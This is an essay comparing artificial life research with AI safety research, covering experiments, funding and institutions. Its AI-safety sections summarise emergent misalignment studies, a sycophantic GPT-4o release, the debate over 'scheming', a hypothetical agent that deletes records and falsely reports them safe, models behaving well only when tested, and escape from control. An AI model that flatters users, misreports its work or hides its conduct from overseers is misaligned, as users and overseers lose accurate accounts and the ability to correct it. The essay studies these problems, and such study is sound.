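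Cowan's complaint is the most useful of these because it points to a missing step. A researcher who notices a resemblance still has to work out what else would be true if the model were right, and then check whether it is. The physicist Per Bak, another member of the institute's circle, had a theory that could be checked this way. He predicted that small avalanches in a growing sandpile would be common and large ones rare, in a definite mathematical proportion. Sidney Nagel and others at the University of Chicago tested this with sand and found that their pile tended to alternate between standing still and collapsing on a large scale. Bak answered that other experiments supported him, and both sides could run more experiments.

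Horgan also made a more sweeping argument, citing a paper by the philosopher Naomi Oreskes and colleagues. They held that nobody can prove a numerical model of a natural system true, because our knowledge of nature is always partial. Horgan thought this ruled out inferring simple rules in nature from simple rules in a computer. But the argument would apply equally to weather forecasting, and people reasonably rely on forecasts because they can compare them with the next day's weather. Artificial life researchers seldom had comparable observations to check their models against.

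Without such a check, a flexible model can mislead its builder. At the Prague workshop that Wheeler and colleagues reported on, Anil Seth warned that a simulation with many adjustable settings may be "what-you-want-is-what-you-get". Another speaker, Seth Bullock, worried that audiences "project" reality onto simple simulations and mistake a superficial likeness to real animals for the point of the model.

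Rocha argues that even good simulations could not surprise researchers as much as laboratory work does. For example, mice survived after biologists deleted DNA that they had assumed to be essential because it had stayed nearly identical across species. Biologists also found that RNA that doesn't code for any protein plays a large part in regulating genes. Few artificial life models could have produced findings like these, because their designers usually decide in advance what each gene does and leave only the genes' combined behaviour to emerge. Rocha thinks artificial life's most successful research rarely does more than show artificial organisms behaving like real ones.

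The Tierra simulation produced parasites that no one had planned. But researchers learn only about Tierra from such a surprise, whereas biologists learn about a real animal when mice survive without DNA that biologists had thought essential.

According to Li Vigni, Ellen Goldberg, a microbiologist who became president of the Santa Fe Institute in 1996, responded to the criticism by trying to repair the institute's public image by "putting theory into practice". That year's advertisement for postdoctoral researchers promised special consideration to applicants whose projects included experiments or data collection. They would have to do this work elsewhere, since three years earlier, while seeking permission to move into its residential neighbourhood, the institute had assured the town that its "only experiments are conducted on whiteboards and computers".

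Its bulletins later reported collaborations with immunologists and neurophysiologists. This was a sensible change, but it helped the study of complex systems in general more than it helped artificial life. An immunologist can help a modeller check whether a model of immune cells is right, but has no specimen of life as it could be to compare with an artificial life model.

### The Avida experiment

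The strongest counterexample is a 2003 experiment with Avida, which Lenski, Ofria and colleagues reported in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*. They studied how evolution produces features like the eye that need many parts working together, a question that had troubled Darwin. They started 50 populations of 3,600 identical programs that could only copy themselves, and gave extra processing time to any program that evolved one of nine logical operations. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings of ones and zeros and marks every position where they match. It evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. When the researchers rewarded only EQU and none of the simpler operations, it evolved in none of 50, even though those populations tried out more variants. Because the computer kept a complete record, they could trace every ancestor, which nobody can do with fossils. In three of the 23 populations,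 EQU depended on a mutation one step earlier that had been harmful when it arose. The researchers expected critics to say that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding the simpler steps, and replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps.

Biologists argued about the details of the experiment. Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, thought the harmful stepping stones were less surprising than they seemed. A harmful mutation that arises at rate *u* and reduces fitness by a fraction *s* lasts for about 1/*s* generations before selection removes it. If a second mutation that rescues it arises at rate *v*, useful pairs accumulate at a rate of about *uv*/*s*. Making both mutations a thousand times rarer therefore makes such pairs a million times rarer. Mutations were very frequent in Avida, and Barton and Zuidema pointed out that this route would be unlikely in most real organisms.

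They also complained that artificial life, including the work of Lenski's team, was "rather isolated from traditional evolutionary biology" and too often ignored its established theories. But they thought such models could help explain which traits can arise. Population genetics describes how a trait spreads once someone has specified how useful it is, but explains little about how such traits become possible. This is a much better reception than Maynard Smith gave. The Avida study earned it by addressing an old question in biology with a controlled comparison, and biologists could accept the result without agreeing that the programs were alive.

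### Emergent misalignment

AI safety researchers can find real behavior to test more easily than artificial life researchers can, because millions of people use the systems they study. One of their most discussed results is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it behave badly in general.

In the basic experiment, researchers take a model that already behaves well and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In a common version, the examples show an assistant giving users code with security flaws without mentioning the flaws. The researchers then ask the model questions unrelated to code and count the hostile, deceptive or dangerous answers. For comparison, they train another copy of the original model on similar code, but in these examples the user asks for insecure code to use in teaching. If only the first copy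 gives harmful answers, the flawed code can't be the whole cause, and the model may have learned something more general about being harmful.

Even businesses with no interest in superintelligence would want to know whether fine-tuning a model on a batch of bad examples could spoil its behaviour on other tasks.

Later studies found that the effect is real but much less universal than the early reports suggested. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) collects several of them. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 models with publicly available weights. The misalignment appeared consistently in only two when they repeated the training from different random starting points, and it was concentrated in the largest models. Dickson (2025) found misaligned answers well under 1% of the time, about ten times the rate before fine-tuning. The educational version also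 raised the rate, so the comparison was less clean than intended. Tice and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent the effect by changing a model's original training data, but none of their four mixtures stopped it.

A rate below 1% can still matter. At 0.5%, a million answers would include 5,000 harmful ones. But these figures come from models that researchers deliberately trained on bad examples, so they are not estimates of how often an ordinary chatbot misbehaves.

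Researchers have also begun to explain the effect. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) looked for training schedules that would teach the narrow task equally well and do less damage elsewhere, but found no strong examples. More encouragingly, it found that a model's internal activity as it read a test question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be after fine-tuning. The researchers worked out what they should be able to measure if their explanation was right, and then measured it, which is the step Cowan found missing at Santa Fe.

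AI safety's advantage here is that its experiments can study the kind of models people use, as Schreiber and Goldstein's did. Anyone with a computer could rerun Tierra, but they would learn only about Tierra. Schreiber and Goldstein could also show that the problem was less common than others had thought, which would be useful to a company deciding how much to worry.

### Failures and monitors in public use

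Outsiders can see a deployed model fail without anyone writing a paper about it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model flattered them and praised plainly bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May. Among other changes, it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreement, and OpenAI thought the new signal had weakened another one that had been limiting flattery. Results from automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among those it used to decide on a release, and it released the model.

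Alignment researchers had warned for years that a system trained to win people's approval may learn to please them when it should help them. OpenAI's sycophantic update was unusually direct confirmation, in a product with hundreds of millions of users. But it supports only the modest version of the warning. The model was not pursuing a hidden plan, people noticed the problem almost at once, and OpenAI could restore the earlier version. Ordinary users also did more to expose the problem than safety tests did.

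Interpretability researchers hope to catch problems that are harder to see from outside a model. Jack Lindsey set out the new plans of Anthropic's team in *Interpretability team priorities update*. A full account of how a neural network works has proved difficult to produce, so the team is concentrating on safety work that could be useful within 18 months. It has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers, into readable text. Anthropic now runs monitors in production that build on these tools, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

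A fluent sentence about what a model is "thinking" is very easy to believe, so Cowan's reminiscence syndrome could return here. The text could sound right for reasons unrelated to what the network is computing. Researchers can guard against this by altering the internal activity and checking whether the model's behaviour changes in the way the text implies.

Anthropic is not alone in lowering its ambitions. Transformer reported that Google DeepMind had effectively pulled back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had called the surge of interest in that approach "misguided". Anthropic's change differs from artificial life's retreat from its grand aims, though it may resemble it, because Anthropic is dropping a goal that proved too hard while keeping tools it can use immediately. When Tierra levelled off, nobody had an immediate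 use for the parts that worked.

### The ape-language comparison

Researchers who have a real system to study may still study it badly. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The researchers all worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, so it is hard to dismiss them as people who think the subject is silly.

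They compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The best-known chimpanzee in that research, Nim Chimpsky, learned many signs and produced long strings of them. His trainer, the psychologist Herbert Terrace, at first thought that Nim was making sentences. After studying video recordings, Terrace concluded in 1979 that Nim was mostly imitating his teachers or responding to their prompts. Although Nim was a real animal and people cared a great deal whether he could talk, they were still wrong about him for years.

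Summerfield and his co-authors argue that researchers in both fields attribute human traits to their subjects too readily, rely on anecdotes and descriptions of striking behaviour, and lack a strong theory of what they are looking for. Many of the papers on scheming also come from a small group of overlapping authors who already believe that very powerful AI is near. In a passage that Transformer quotes, Summerfield's team warns of "an ever-present risk of researcher bias and 'groupthink'". They want people to study scheming more rigorously, and don't conclude that the risk of it is imaginary.

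Researchers who study scheming have some good replies. Anyone with access to a model can run it a thousand times, change one sentence of its instructions and compare the results, whereas nobody could copy the chimpanzee Nim and raise him again with a different teacher. For some purposes it also doesn't matter whether a model has humanlike intentions. If an AI agent deletes records it was told to keep and then reports that they are safe, its owner has a problem either way.

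The second reply is only partly right, because calling a system "scheming" also predicts how it will behave. A system that is pursuing a hidden goal should pursue it in other situations, while one that is imitating a story from its training data may not. Researchers can't tell which to expect from a single alarming transcript.

Bias is a problem on the other side too. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. Sceptical results from a company therefore need the same scrutiny as alarming ones, though this doesn't excuse weak evidence of scheming.

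Methods seem to be improving in the neighbouring research on emergent misalignment. The later studies used comparison groups, repeated their training runs, measured how models behaved beforehand and tried many models, and several reported results that made the effect look smaller. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* lists outside findings that limit its own claims. Other groups did much of the correcting within about a year, whereas Terrace had to correct himself after years of work with one animal. This does not amount to progress on scheming itself, where the central question is about strategy and is much harder to settle by counting bad answers.

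### From present models to future ones

The claims that made AI safety a speculative field are about systems far more capable than today's. Evidence from present models helps test those claims only if future systems resemble them in the ways that matter. Artificial life researchers needed a similar assumption, that what they found in a program would hold for life in general.

Their step was harder to check because learning about life from Tierra means assuming that its programs share whatever is essential to living things, and nobody knows what that is. Cleland, the philosopher who compared synthetic cells to a car with plastic parts, told Scientific American that software has the opposite fault of being too abstract. A loose enough description of life will include things that aren't alive. Hayles asked how anyone in the late twentieth century could believe that computer code was alive.

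AI safety researchers can take for granted that a language model is an AI system. Their assumption is about how AI systems change over time, and they can test it when a company releases a more capable model by seeing whether a problem they found in the old one has grown, shrunk or disappeared. Artificial life researchers couldn't expect a new kind of organism every few months against which to check whether Tierra had been a good guide.

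Even comparisons between existing models have produced mixed results so far. Emergent misalignment was concentrated in the largest models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, which might suggest that it gets worse as models improve, but Dickson found no statistically significant trend with size. Besides size, companies also change the training data and the methods they use to correct bad behaviour from one model to the next.

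Extrapolating further is even riskier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some kind of misbehaviour appears in 0.1% of tests on one model, 0.2% on the next and 0.4% on the one after that. It would be reasonable to expect about 0.8% on a fourth. But the rate can't keep doubling, because it would pass 100% eight models after the third. We can't tell from the first three figures when the doubling would stop.

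Failures in today's systems are more informative than successes. If fine-tuning on insecure code makes one model hostile, that refutes the claim that it can't happen, just as Avida showed that small rewarded steps can build a complex function. But one case isn't enough to estimate how often the same thing will happen in other systems. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, especially from very capable models. A model that can recognise a test might behave well because it is being tested, so researchers would need other evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time.

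Researchers can learn a lot from today's models about their immediate successors, but less and less about later systems. That is still a large advantage over artificial life, where the step from program to organism never got easier with practice. AI safety researchers could use this advantage better by publishing forecasts, before a new model comes out, of how often a particular failure will occur and under what conditions. If they were usually right about the next model, outsiders would have some reason to listen to them about the one after it.

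Forecasts can't fully settle the most important case, a system capable enough to do great damage if it escaped control. Researchers can study parts of that situation in advance, but the first full test would be the situation itself. Ray had a much easier version of this problem. He worried that self-copying programs evolving in a real computer's own code might become hard-to-eradicate viruses, so he ran Tierra on a simulated computer. Outside it, the organisms were only data. He could do that because he didn't need them to be useful to anyone, whereas companies build AI agents to act on real computers, with access to their customers' files and accounts.

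## Who pays: companies and philanthropists

The companies that build AI agents also employ many of the people who study whether those agents are safe. Artificial life never had employers like these. Universities and government laboratories paid most of its researchers, and the institute where many of them met relied on grants, gifts and money from a few curious companies.

### Where the Santa Fe Institute's money came from

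The Santa Fe Institute's budget had reached $3.4 million by 1993. Its *1993 Annual Report on Scientific Programs* (1993) lists the sources. The MacArthur Foundation gave $500,000, the National Science Foundation $341,000 and the Department of Energy $268,000. Businesses and other foundations gave $426,000, the trustees $325,000 and individual donors $100,000. The institute could spend this money on any research it chose. Another $1.44 million came from about 70 grants for particular projects, averaging roughly $20,000 each.

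The Santa Fe Institute's main sponsors asked for little in return. In a message for the institute's tenth anniversary, its president, Edward Knapp, named MacArthur, the two government agencies and Citibank as the key early supporters and wrote that they "gave us great leeway" (Santa Fe Institute, 1994). The grants listed in the MacArthur Foundation's *Santa Fe Institute* support his account. They total about $9.1 million between 1984 and 2013, and nearly 90% of that was for general operations. The National Science Foundation gave $788,460 for 1988 to 1991 through its physics division, while conceding that it was far from clear how well the approach would work.

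The institute had no permanent faculty, so very little of this money went to permanent salaries. In 1993 it had eight to ten postdoctoral fellows on two- or three-year appointments, four scientists on long stays, a few professors on leave and a stream of visitors. About 40 researchers were there at any one time, and they got a shared office and a workstation. Langton was attached to both the institute and Los Alamos. For most people in artificial life, then, the institute paid for time with other researchers, while their salaries came from elsewhere.

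The institute boasted in the same report that it had created artificial life "virtually single-handedly", but it didn't publish a separate budget for the field. The number of pages its reports gave artificial life is a crude guide to the field's share of the money. In the Santa Fe Institute's *1992 Annual Report on Scientific Programs* (1992), artificial life was one of nine research areas and filled about five of more than sixty pages. A year later it was a subsection of under three pages, although related work such as Tierra also appeared elsewhere. Even if artificial life got a tenth of the 1993 budget, which seems generous, that was only $340,000.

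None of the descriptions of MacArthur's 11 grants mentions artificial life. The National Science Foundation did support artificial life by name, with $24,000 for a three-day workshop that Langton helped organise in February 1994. The workshop was meant to get about 20 leading biologists and modellers working together on unsolved problems in biology. The planned participants included Maynard Smith, whose "fact-free science" remark appeared in print sixteen months later. The institute received $2.98 million, more than 120 times as much, for a project on how societies withstand shocks, according to the James S. McDonnell Foundation's *A Founding Program on Robustness of Social Processes*.

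### Companies that wanted the methods

It would be easy to conclude that artificial life had no industrial patrons, but it had several.

Citicorp, Citibank's parent company, was the Santa Fe Institute's first big corporate supporter. Its chairman, John Reed, wanted a better understanding of world financial markets than academic economists could offer, and his challenge led the institute to start its economics programme in 1987. In June 1992 the institute set up a Business Network, whose members paid at least $25,000 a year. The network had 13 member companies by November 1993. By 1999 it had more than 55, according to *A Broad Research Project on the Sciences of Complexity*, the institute's final report to the Department of Energy. At the original minimum fee, 55 members would have paid nearly $1.4 million a year.

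Games companies were among the most natural customers. Maxis, which made SimCity, SimAnt and SimLife, had a long relationship with the institute and also built simulations for businesses, including one of an oil refinery for Chevron. In 1993 Maxis and the consulting firm Coopers & Lybrand began work on a simulation of the telecommunications industry that drew directly on the institute's research. In 1996 a British company, CyberLife, released Creatures, a game whose animals had simulated genes, brains and body chemistry. Apple had shown an interest by 1990, when Yaeger wrote *Artificial Life II Conference Report* for its research group. Yaeger counted about 340 scientists at the second conference, up from about 160 at the first.

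Rodney Brooks, who co-edited the proceedings of artificial life's 1994 conference, had already co-founded the robotics company iRobot, which later made the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In Japan, the telecommunications laboratory ATR hosted a major artificial life conference in late 1993 and gave Ray a place to continue his work on digital evolution.

Consultants and manufacturers were mostly interested in the institute's wider research on complex systems. McKinsey matched some of the government's support for the economics programme, and the tractor maker John Deere hoped to use the ideas in its factories. Four companies spun off from the institute's research, including the forecasting business that Farmer had left Los Alamos to start. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also gave $2.2 million between 1995 and 1998 for work that included self-repairing computer systems and autonomous robots.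 The institute had put its own seed money into Langton's Swarm software. The Department of Defense later funded a $2 million project elsewhere that grew out of Swarm and aimed to help commanders follow what is happening on a battlefield.

Industry paid for some of artificial life's ideas, but no customer needed a program to be alive. Maxis needed ants that were fun to watch, and Citicorp needed a better picture of markets. Once a company had learned how to simulate many simple agents, or how to breed solutions to a scheduling problem, it could hire a programmer and continue the work itself, and it had no reason to keep supporting a general theory of life.

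AI companies have a more lasting need for safety research. Each new model can behave badly in ways its predecessor did not, so a developer cannot pay for the research once and then stop.

### Why artificial life stayed on the computer

The institute's founders had hoped for much more money. Li Vigni found a planning document from 1984 with a target of $230 million (around $700 million in 2025 dollars). Of this, $80 million was for forty professorial chairs, $60 million for a hundred scientists and $20 million for laboratories, offices and seminar rooms. Another account puts the goal at $100 million. The institute had about $100,000 in its first year and just over $1 million in 1988.

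The institute's small budget made computers the obvious purchase. By 1988 it could give each faculty member a Macintosh and connect to supercomputers elsewhere. A biology laboratory has to pay for benches, ventilation, technicians, waste disposal and a supply of living things every year. Daniel Stein, who was at the institute in the 1980s, told Li Vigni that starting an experimental programme from scratch "requires a massive financial investment". Computing has remained cheaper. In 2013 the institute replaced its computer cluster for $50,000, and even when its budget had grown to about $12 million a year, it spent only around 2% on technology.

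Low costs also made it easy to try odd ideas, which was very good for a young field. The institute told the Department of Energy that it could encourage risky research because the cost was so low, and that some projects needed too little money to justify a formal grant application. A researcher could get a digital ecosystem running in less time than a biologist needed to order equipment. But a field that selects its projects this way will fill up with simulations, and the evidence that could have persuaded biologists required more expensive research.

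The budget only partly explains the institute's reliance on computers, and Li Vigni doesn't claim otherwise. The founders were already thinking about supercomputers at their first meetings. Even in the $230 million plan, laboratories, offices and classrooms together made up less than a tenth of the total. With more money, the institute would probably have been more mixed, but it would still have relied heavily on computers.

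### Where AI safety's money comes from

AI safety's best-documented funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, reported in late 2025 that the organisation had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI". The recipients included non-profits, universities and individual researchers. That is about $107 million a year, and if that pace has held, the total will pass $300 million by the end of 2026.

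In a typical case, money from Facebook shares goes to Coefficient, which funds a training programme or research non-profit, which then pays a researcher's stipend. Coefficient wants its grants to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and its own staff judge whether they do. Non-profits rely on donors like Coefficient partly because US federal funding agencies, according to Transformer, have limited interest in funding alignment research.

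Governments also fund AI safety research, but they spend less than companies and philanthropists. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a research fund of about £15 million. Even this fund had private partners, including Anthropic and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences.

Companies are probably the largest source of AI safety funding, and their spending is certainly the hardest to measure. They don't report safety research separately in their accounts, and it would be hard to decide what to count, because an engineer who trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests is working on both safety and the product. But the sums could easily be large. To use invented numbers, a company that employed 200 people on safety at $500,000 each would spend $100 million a year before paying for any computing. That is about as much as Coefficient gives to everyone in the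 field.

US consumer prices rose about 2.2-fold between 1993 and 2025, so the table compares the two fields' funding in approximate 2025 dollars.

| Funding | What it includes | Original amount | In 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Fe Institute, 1993 | Its whole budget, for all subjects | $3.4 million | $7.6 million |
| Artificial life's share, 1993 | A generous guess of one tenth | $340,000 | $760,000 |
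| Artificial life workshop, 1994 | One National Science Foundation grant | $24,000 | $52,000 |
| DARPA grant, 1995–98, per year | Complex adaptive systems, including robots | $550,000 | $1.1 million |
| Coefficient Giving, 2024–25, per year | Its AI grants only, with no company or public money | $107 million | $107 million |

Coefficient, one AI safety funder, was therefore giving about 14 times as much each year as the whole Santa Fe Institute had in 1993, and perhaps 140 times as much as artificial life received there. The comparison leaves out artificial life researchers' university salaries and their grants in Europe and Japan, as well as everything AI companies spend. Both omissions are large, but even if artificial life had received ten times as much as the whole institute had, that would still have been less than Coefficient alone was giving.

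AI safety research also costs more than artificial life research. Transformer puts the cost of the computing needed to train one leading model in 2025 at hundreds of millions of dollars. Tierra cost Ray far less than a leading model would cost an alignment researcher. Transformer also puts OpenAI's median technical salary at about five times a computer science doctoral student's stipend.

### Why AI companies pay

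The simplest reason companies pay for AI safety research is that their products have to behave as intended. OpenAI had to withdraw an overly flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and a company would much rather find such a fault before release. Customers care too. A bank that gives an AI agent access to its clients' accounts will want to know what stops the agent from emptying them, and regulators will ask the bank the same question.

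Safety research can also make models better. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, showed how to train an AI system by asking people which of two short clips of its behaviour they preferred. They wanted to give machines goals that nobody can write down precisely. The technique later helped turn raw language models, which only continue a piece of text, into assistants like ChatGPT that answer questions. Artificial life seems to have produced nothing as directly useful to biologists.

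Companies also gain recruits. In the early 2010s, according to Transformer, people who wanted to build highly intelligent machines for humanity's benefit found that DeepMind could offer more resources and research time than a university. Some of them presumably would not have joined a company that dismissed their worries.

Critics suspect a less flattering motive, which Transformer calls "safety-washing". In this account, a company's leaders warn that powerful AI could be catastrophic, cite their safety research as proof that they are the responsible ones, and conclude that they must build it before somebody worse does. Companies do make this argument, but helping a company's image doesn't make a good experiment worse. The more practical worry is what happens to research that makes the company look bad.

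### What a company can stop

Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been "relatively well-insulated" from commercial pressure and that researchers could still pursue work with no obvious commercial use. He thought this would probably be harder now. According to Transformer, the change came in about 2022, when companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind were turning research into products and began to restrict what their staff could publish.

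A former OpenAI employee, who asked to remain anonymous, described the company's review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look rather than whether it was right. Researchers began to avoid projects they didn't expect to get cleared.

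This is one person's account of one company, and some limits are reasonable, since a paper can reveal a trade secret or explain how to get around a safeguard. But if the account is accurate, the worst effect would be that researchers drop ideas because they expect trouble. That would be almost invisible because the papers would never be written, whereas a blocked paper is at least known to its authors.

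A company can also change its mind about safety research, and a public promise of resources can lapse within a year. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on aligning machines much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that safety had taken second place to new products. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised computing power. OpenAI kept working on safety in other teams.

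On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (October 2026) reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

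The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Korbak replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

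Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information was involved and what the rules said about it. Companies need to keep some things confidential, and safety researchers can break rules. But the researchers' fear about their former colleagues could be justified even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. Employees who are unsure what they may share will probably say less than the rules allow to people like METR's evaluators.

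Nothing comparable happened at the Santa Fe Institute, where the sponsors had little at stake in the results. Citicorp's business did not depend on whether Tierra's programs were as lifelike as Ray thought. Sponsors who care little about what researchers find will leave them alone, but will also feel free to stop paying.

### Letting evaluators in

That autumn both Anthropic and OpenAI gave outsiders more access to their work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

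OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each group works within a scope agreed in advance and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The agreements gave METR formal access about a month after OpenAI fired researchers in a dispute that, by Korbak's account, involved contact with METR.

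These terms improve on a system in which a company's own staff need its permission to publish, because an outside evaluator has no salary at the company to lose. But much depends on how narrowly companies use their powers to redact reports and request delays. A redaction can remove a customer's name or a report's most important number. New models arrive every few months, so a delay could leave a report describing a model that hardly anyone still uses.

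The comparison with bank examiners also leaves out their authority. Bank examiners work for a regulator, and a bank can't refuse them. METR's staff are inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited them. They may well be just as careful, but they would have to think about whether a harsh report would affect the next invitation.

### One funder's judgement

Evaluators that want to be independent of AI companies need other funding, which in AI safety usually comes from a small number of donors. Transformer describes a tight circle of funders, linked to effective altruism, who pay for much of the field's research and many of its training programmes. People move between companies, non-profits and grantmakers, and often know one another socially. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled the resulting conflicts of interest in good faith.

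Funders can skew a field even when they act in good faith and nobody suppresses a rival idea. Suppose a funder's staff decide that one approach to alignment is the most promising. They give grants for it, training programmes offer places in it, and newcomers learn it because that is where the jobs are. A few years later there are many papers on it, which makes it look even more promising. Hendrycks made a similar complaint about mechanistic interpretability, whose popularity he attributed partly to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". He isn't a neutral judge, since he runs an organisation with its own research priorities, but a young researcher would find it hard to resist companies and donors who agree with each other.

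The other danger is that the money stops. In November 2022, the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX cost AI safety the FTX Future Fund, which had become one of the field's major donors in less than a year. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered to consider applications from people who had lost funding, which helped them but left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy. If Coefficient withdrew now, it is hard to see who could do the same for its grantees.

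The Santa Fe Institute depended less on any single donor. MacArthur, its biggest named donor in 1993, supplied only about 15% of the budget. MacArthur lists no grants to the institute between 2002 and 2013, but the institute's revenue in 2007 was still more than $11 million, according to The Scientist's *Santa Fe Institute hits hard times*. Having several donors gives less protection against a market crash, however, if they all hold shares. About two thirds of the institute's funding came from private sources, and when markets crashed in 2008, its leaders worried that many donors would cut back at once.

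Artificial life, though, had something close to a single funder in the institute. Its leaders could shift to economics or immunology without losing any of their sponsors, and artificial life researchers had no comparable institution to go to.

### Fields that donors built

Many fields have begun with a few committed donors, so concentrated funding may be normal at this stage. In a study for the same funder, Muehlhauser estimated that bioethics received $10 million to $20 million between the late 1960s and the end of the 1970s from early backers such as the Rockefeller and Kennedy foundations. If those are dollars of the time, that is roughly $60 million to $140 million today. The donors paid for two research centres, a journal, a library and university courses. In 1972 no American medical school that answered a survey required a medical ethics course, and by 1984, 84% did.

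Law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules, grew with even less money. The Olin Foundation and other conservative donors gave at least $4.45 million between 1985 and 1989, or about $12 million in today's money. Much of it went to programmes at elite law schools, and once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had one, other schools wanted one too. Henry Manne, an energetic organiser, had already been running economics courses for judges, and by 1990 about 40% of federal judges had taken one.

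Money alone can't explain the growth of bioethics or of law and economics. American doctors had neglected medical ethics, so bioethicists had little competition when courts and government commissions began to need advice on it. In law and economics, a young scholar could make a name by applying elementary economics to an area of law where nobody had tried it. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology also had loyal donors, who sustained them for decades, but neither field grew much. Donors seem able to speed up the growth of a field that has something useful to offer, but also to sustain one that may not.

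Coefficient's AI grants over two years exceed most of these estimates, even after adjusting for inflation, so the history of early funding is no longer very reassuring for AI safety. Bioethics and the field of law and economics used their early money to get permanent places in universities, which then paid the salaries. AI safety has spent heavily on fellowships and non-profits, whose staff will need another grant in a year or two.

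### Safety work without an independent field

AI companies could take over much of the work on AI safety if the donors left. They already employ many of the researchers and would probably hire more. They would keep testing products before release, training models to follow instructions and watching for misuse, because this work helps them sell AI. Interpretability research could survive by producing practical tools for monitoring models. Someone who judged the field by its number of jobs might not notice a problem.

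Some kinds of work, however, have no obvious buyer. A company has little reason to publish a comparison that ranks its own model last, or to study a danger that would appear only in models it hopes to sell in five years. It has even less reason to pay for research concluding that nobody should build the next model. MIRI's campaign for an international halt therefore couldn't depend on funding from the companies it wants to stop.

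In Muehlhauser's account of the conservative legal movement, the first public-interest law firms were close to local businesses, which sincerely supported limited government until a particular government intervention favoured them. In 1980 a report for one of the movement's donors advised the movement to depend less on business, and several foundations changed their strategy. Safety researchers at AI companies could likewise find themselves relying on sincere promises that the companies abandon when keeping them becomes expensive.

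Artificial life's techniques went into games, robots and business simulations, but the companies that used them had no need to support the field. This did little harm except to people who wanted a theory of life. If the same thing happened to AI safety, companies would keep its tools, but fewer people would be able to tell the public when those tools weren't good enough. METR is in an especially awkward position because it needs donors to pay its staff and companies to give them access.

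## What governments want from each field

A government could get evaluators such as METR out of that position, because it can pay for tests and make companies allow them. Governments also sustain fields less directly. When officials have to decide about something they don't understand, they ask experts for advice. The experts often recommend a committee, a standard or a duty to report, and somebody then has to sit on the committee or check the reports. Employers need people with the right training and universities start to supply them, so the field can manage without patrons who find it exciting.

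### How American hospitals came to need bioethicists

Bioethics grew in this way. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled on the case of Karen Ann Quinlan, an unconscious young woman whose father wanted doctors to remove her ventilator. The judges let him decide in consultation with a hospital "ethics committee". Heitman (1995), in *Institutional Ethics Committees*, explains that they took the idea from an article by the physician Karen Teel and wrongly assumed from it that such committees were common, when hardly any hospitals had one. The judges also seem to have wanted the committee mainly to say whether the patient could recover, a medical question rather than an ethical one.

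Muehlhauser found that bioethicists had prepared for questions like these before officials asked them. Early staff of the Kennedy Institute, one of the donor-funded centres, wrote the Belmont Report, an influential statement of principles for research on human subjects. They also wrote *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook that was ready when medical schools began to require ethics courses.

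Officials could have turned to someone other than bioethicists. Muehlhauser quotes the historian Robert Baker, who points out that European doctors faced the same new technologies but had kept their authority over medical ethics. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated with the legal authorities over euthanasia without involving bioethicists in any major decision. In the United States, the main doctors' association had left ethical questions to each doctor's conscience. Bioethics therefore became a profession in the United States, while the same public problem created very little work for bioethicists in the Netherlands.

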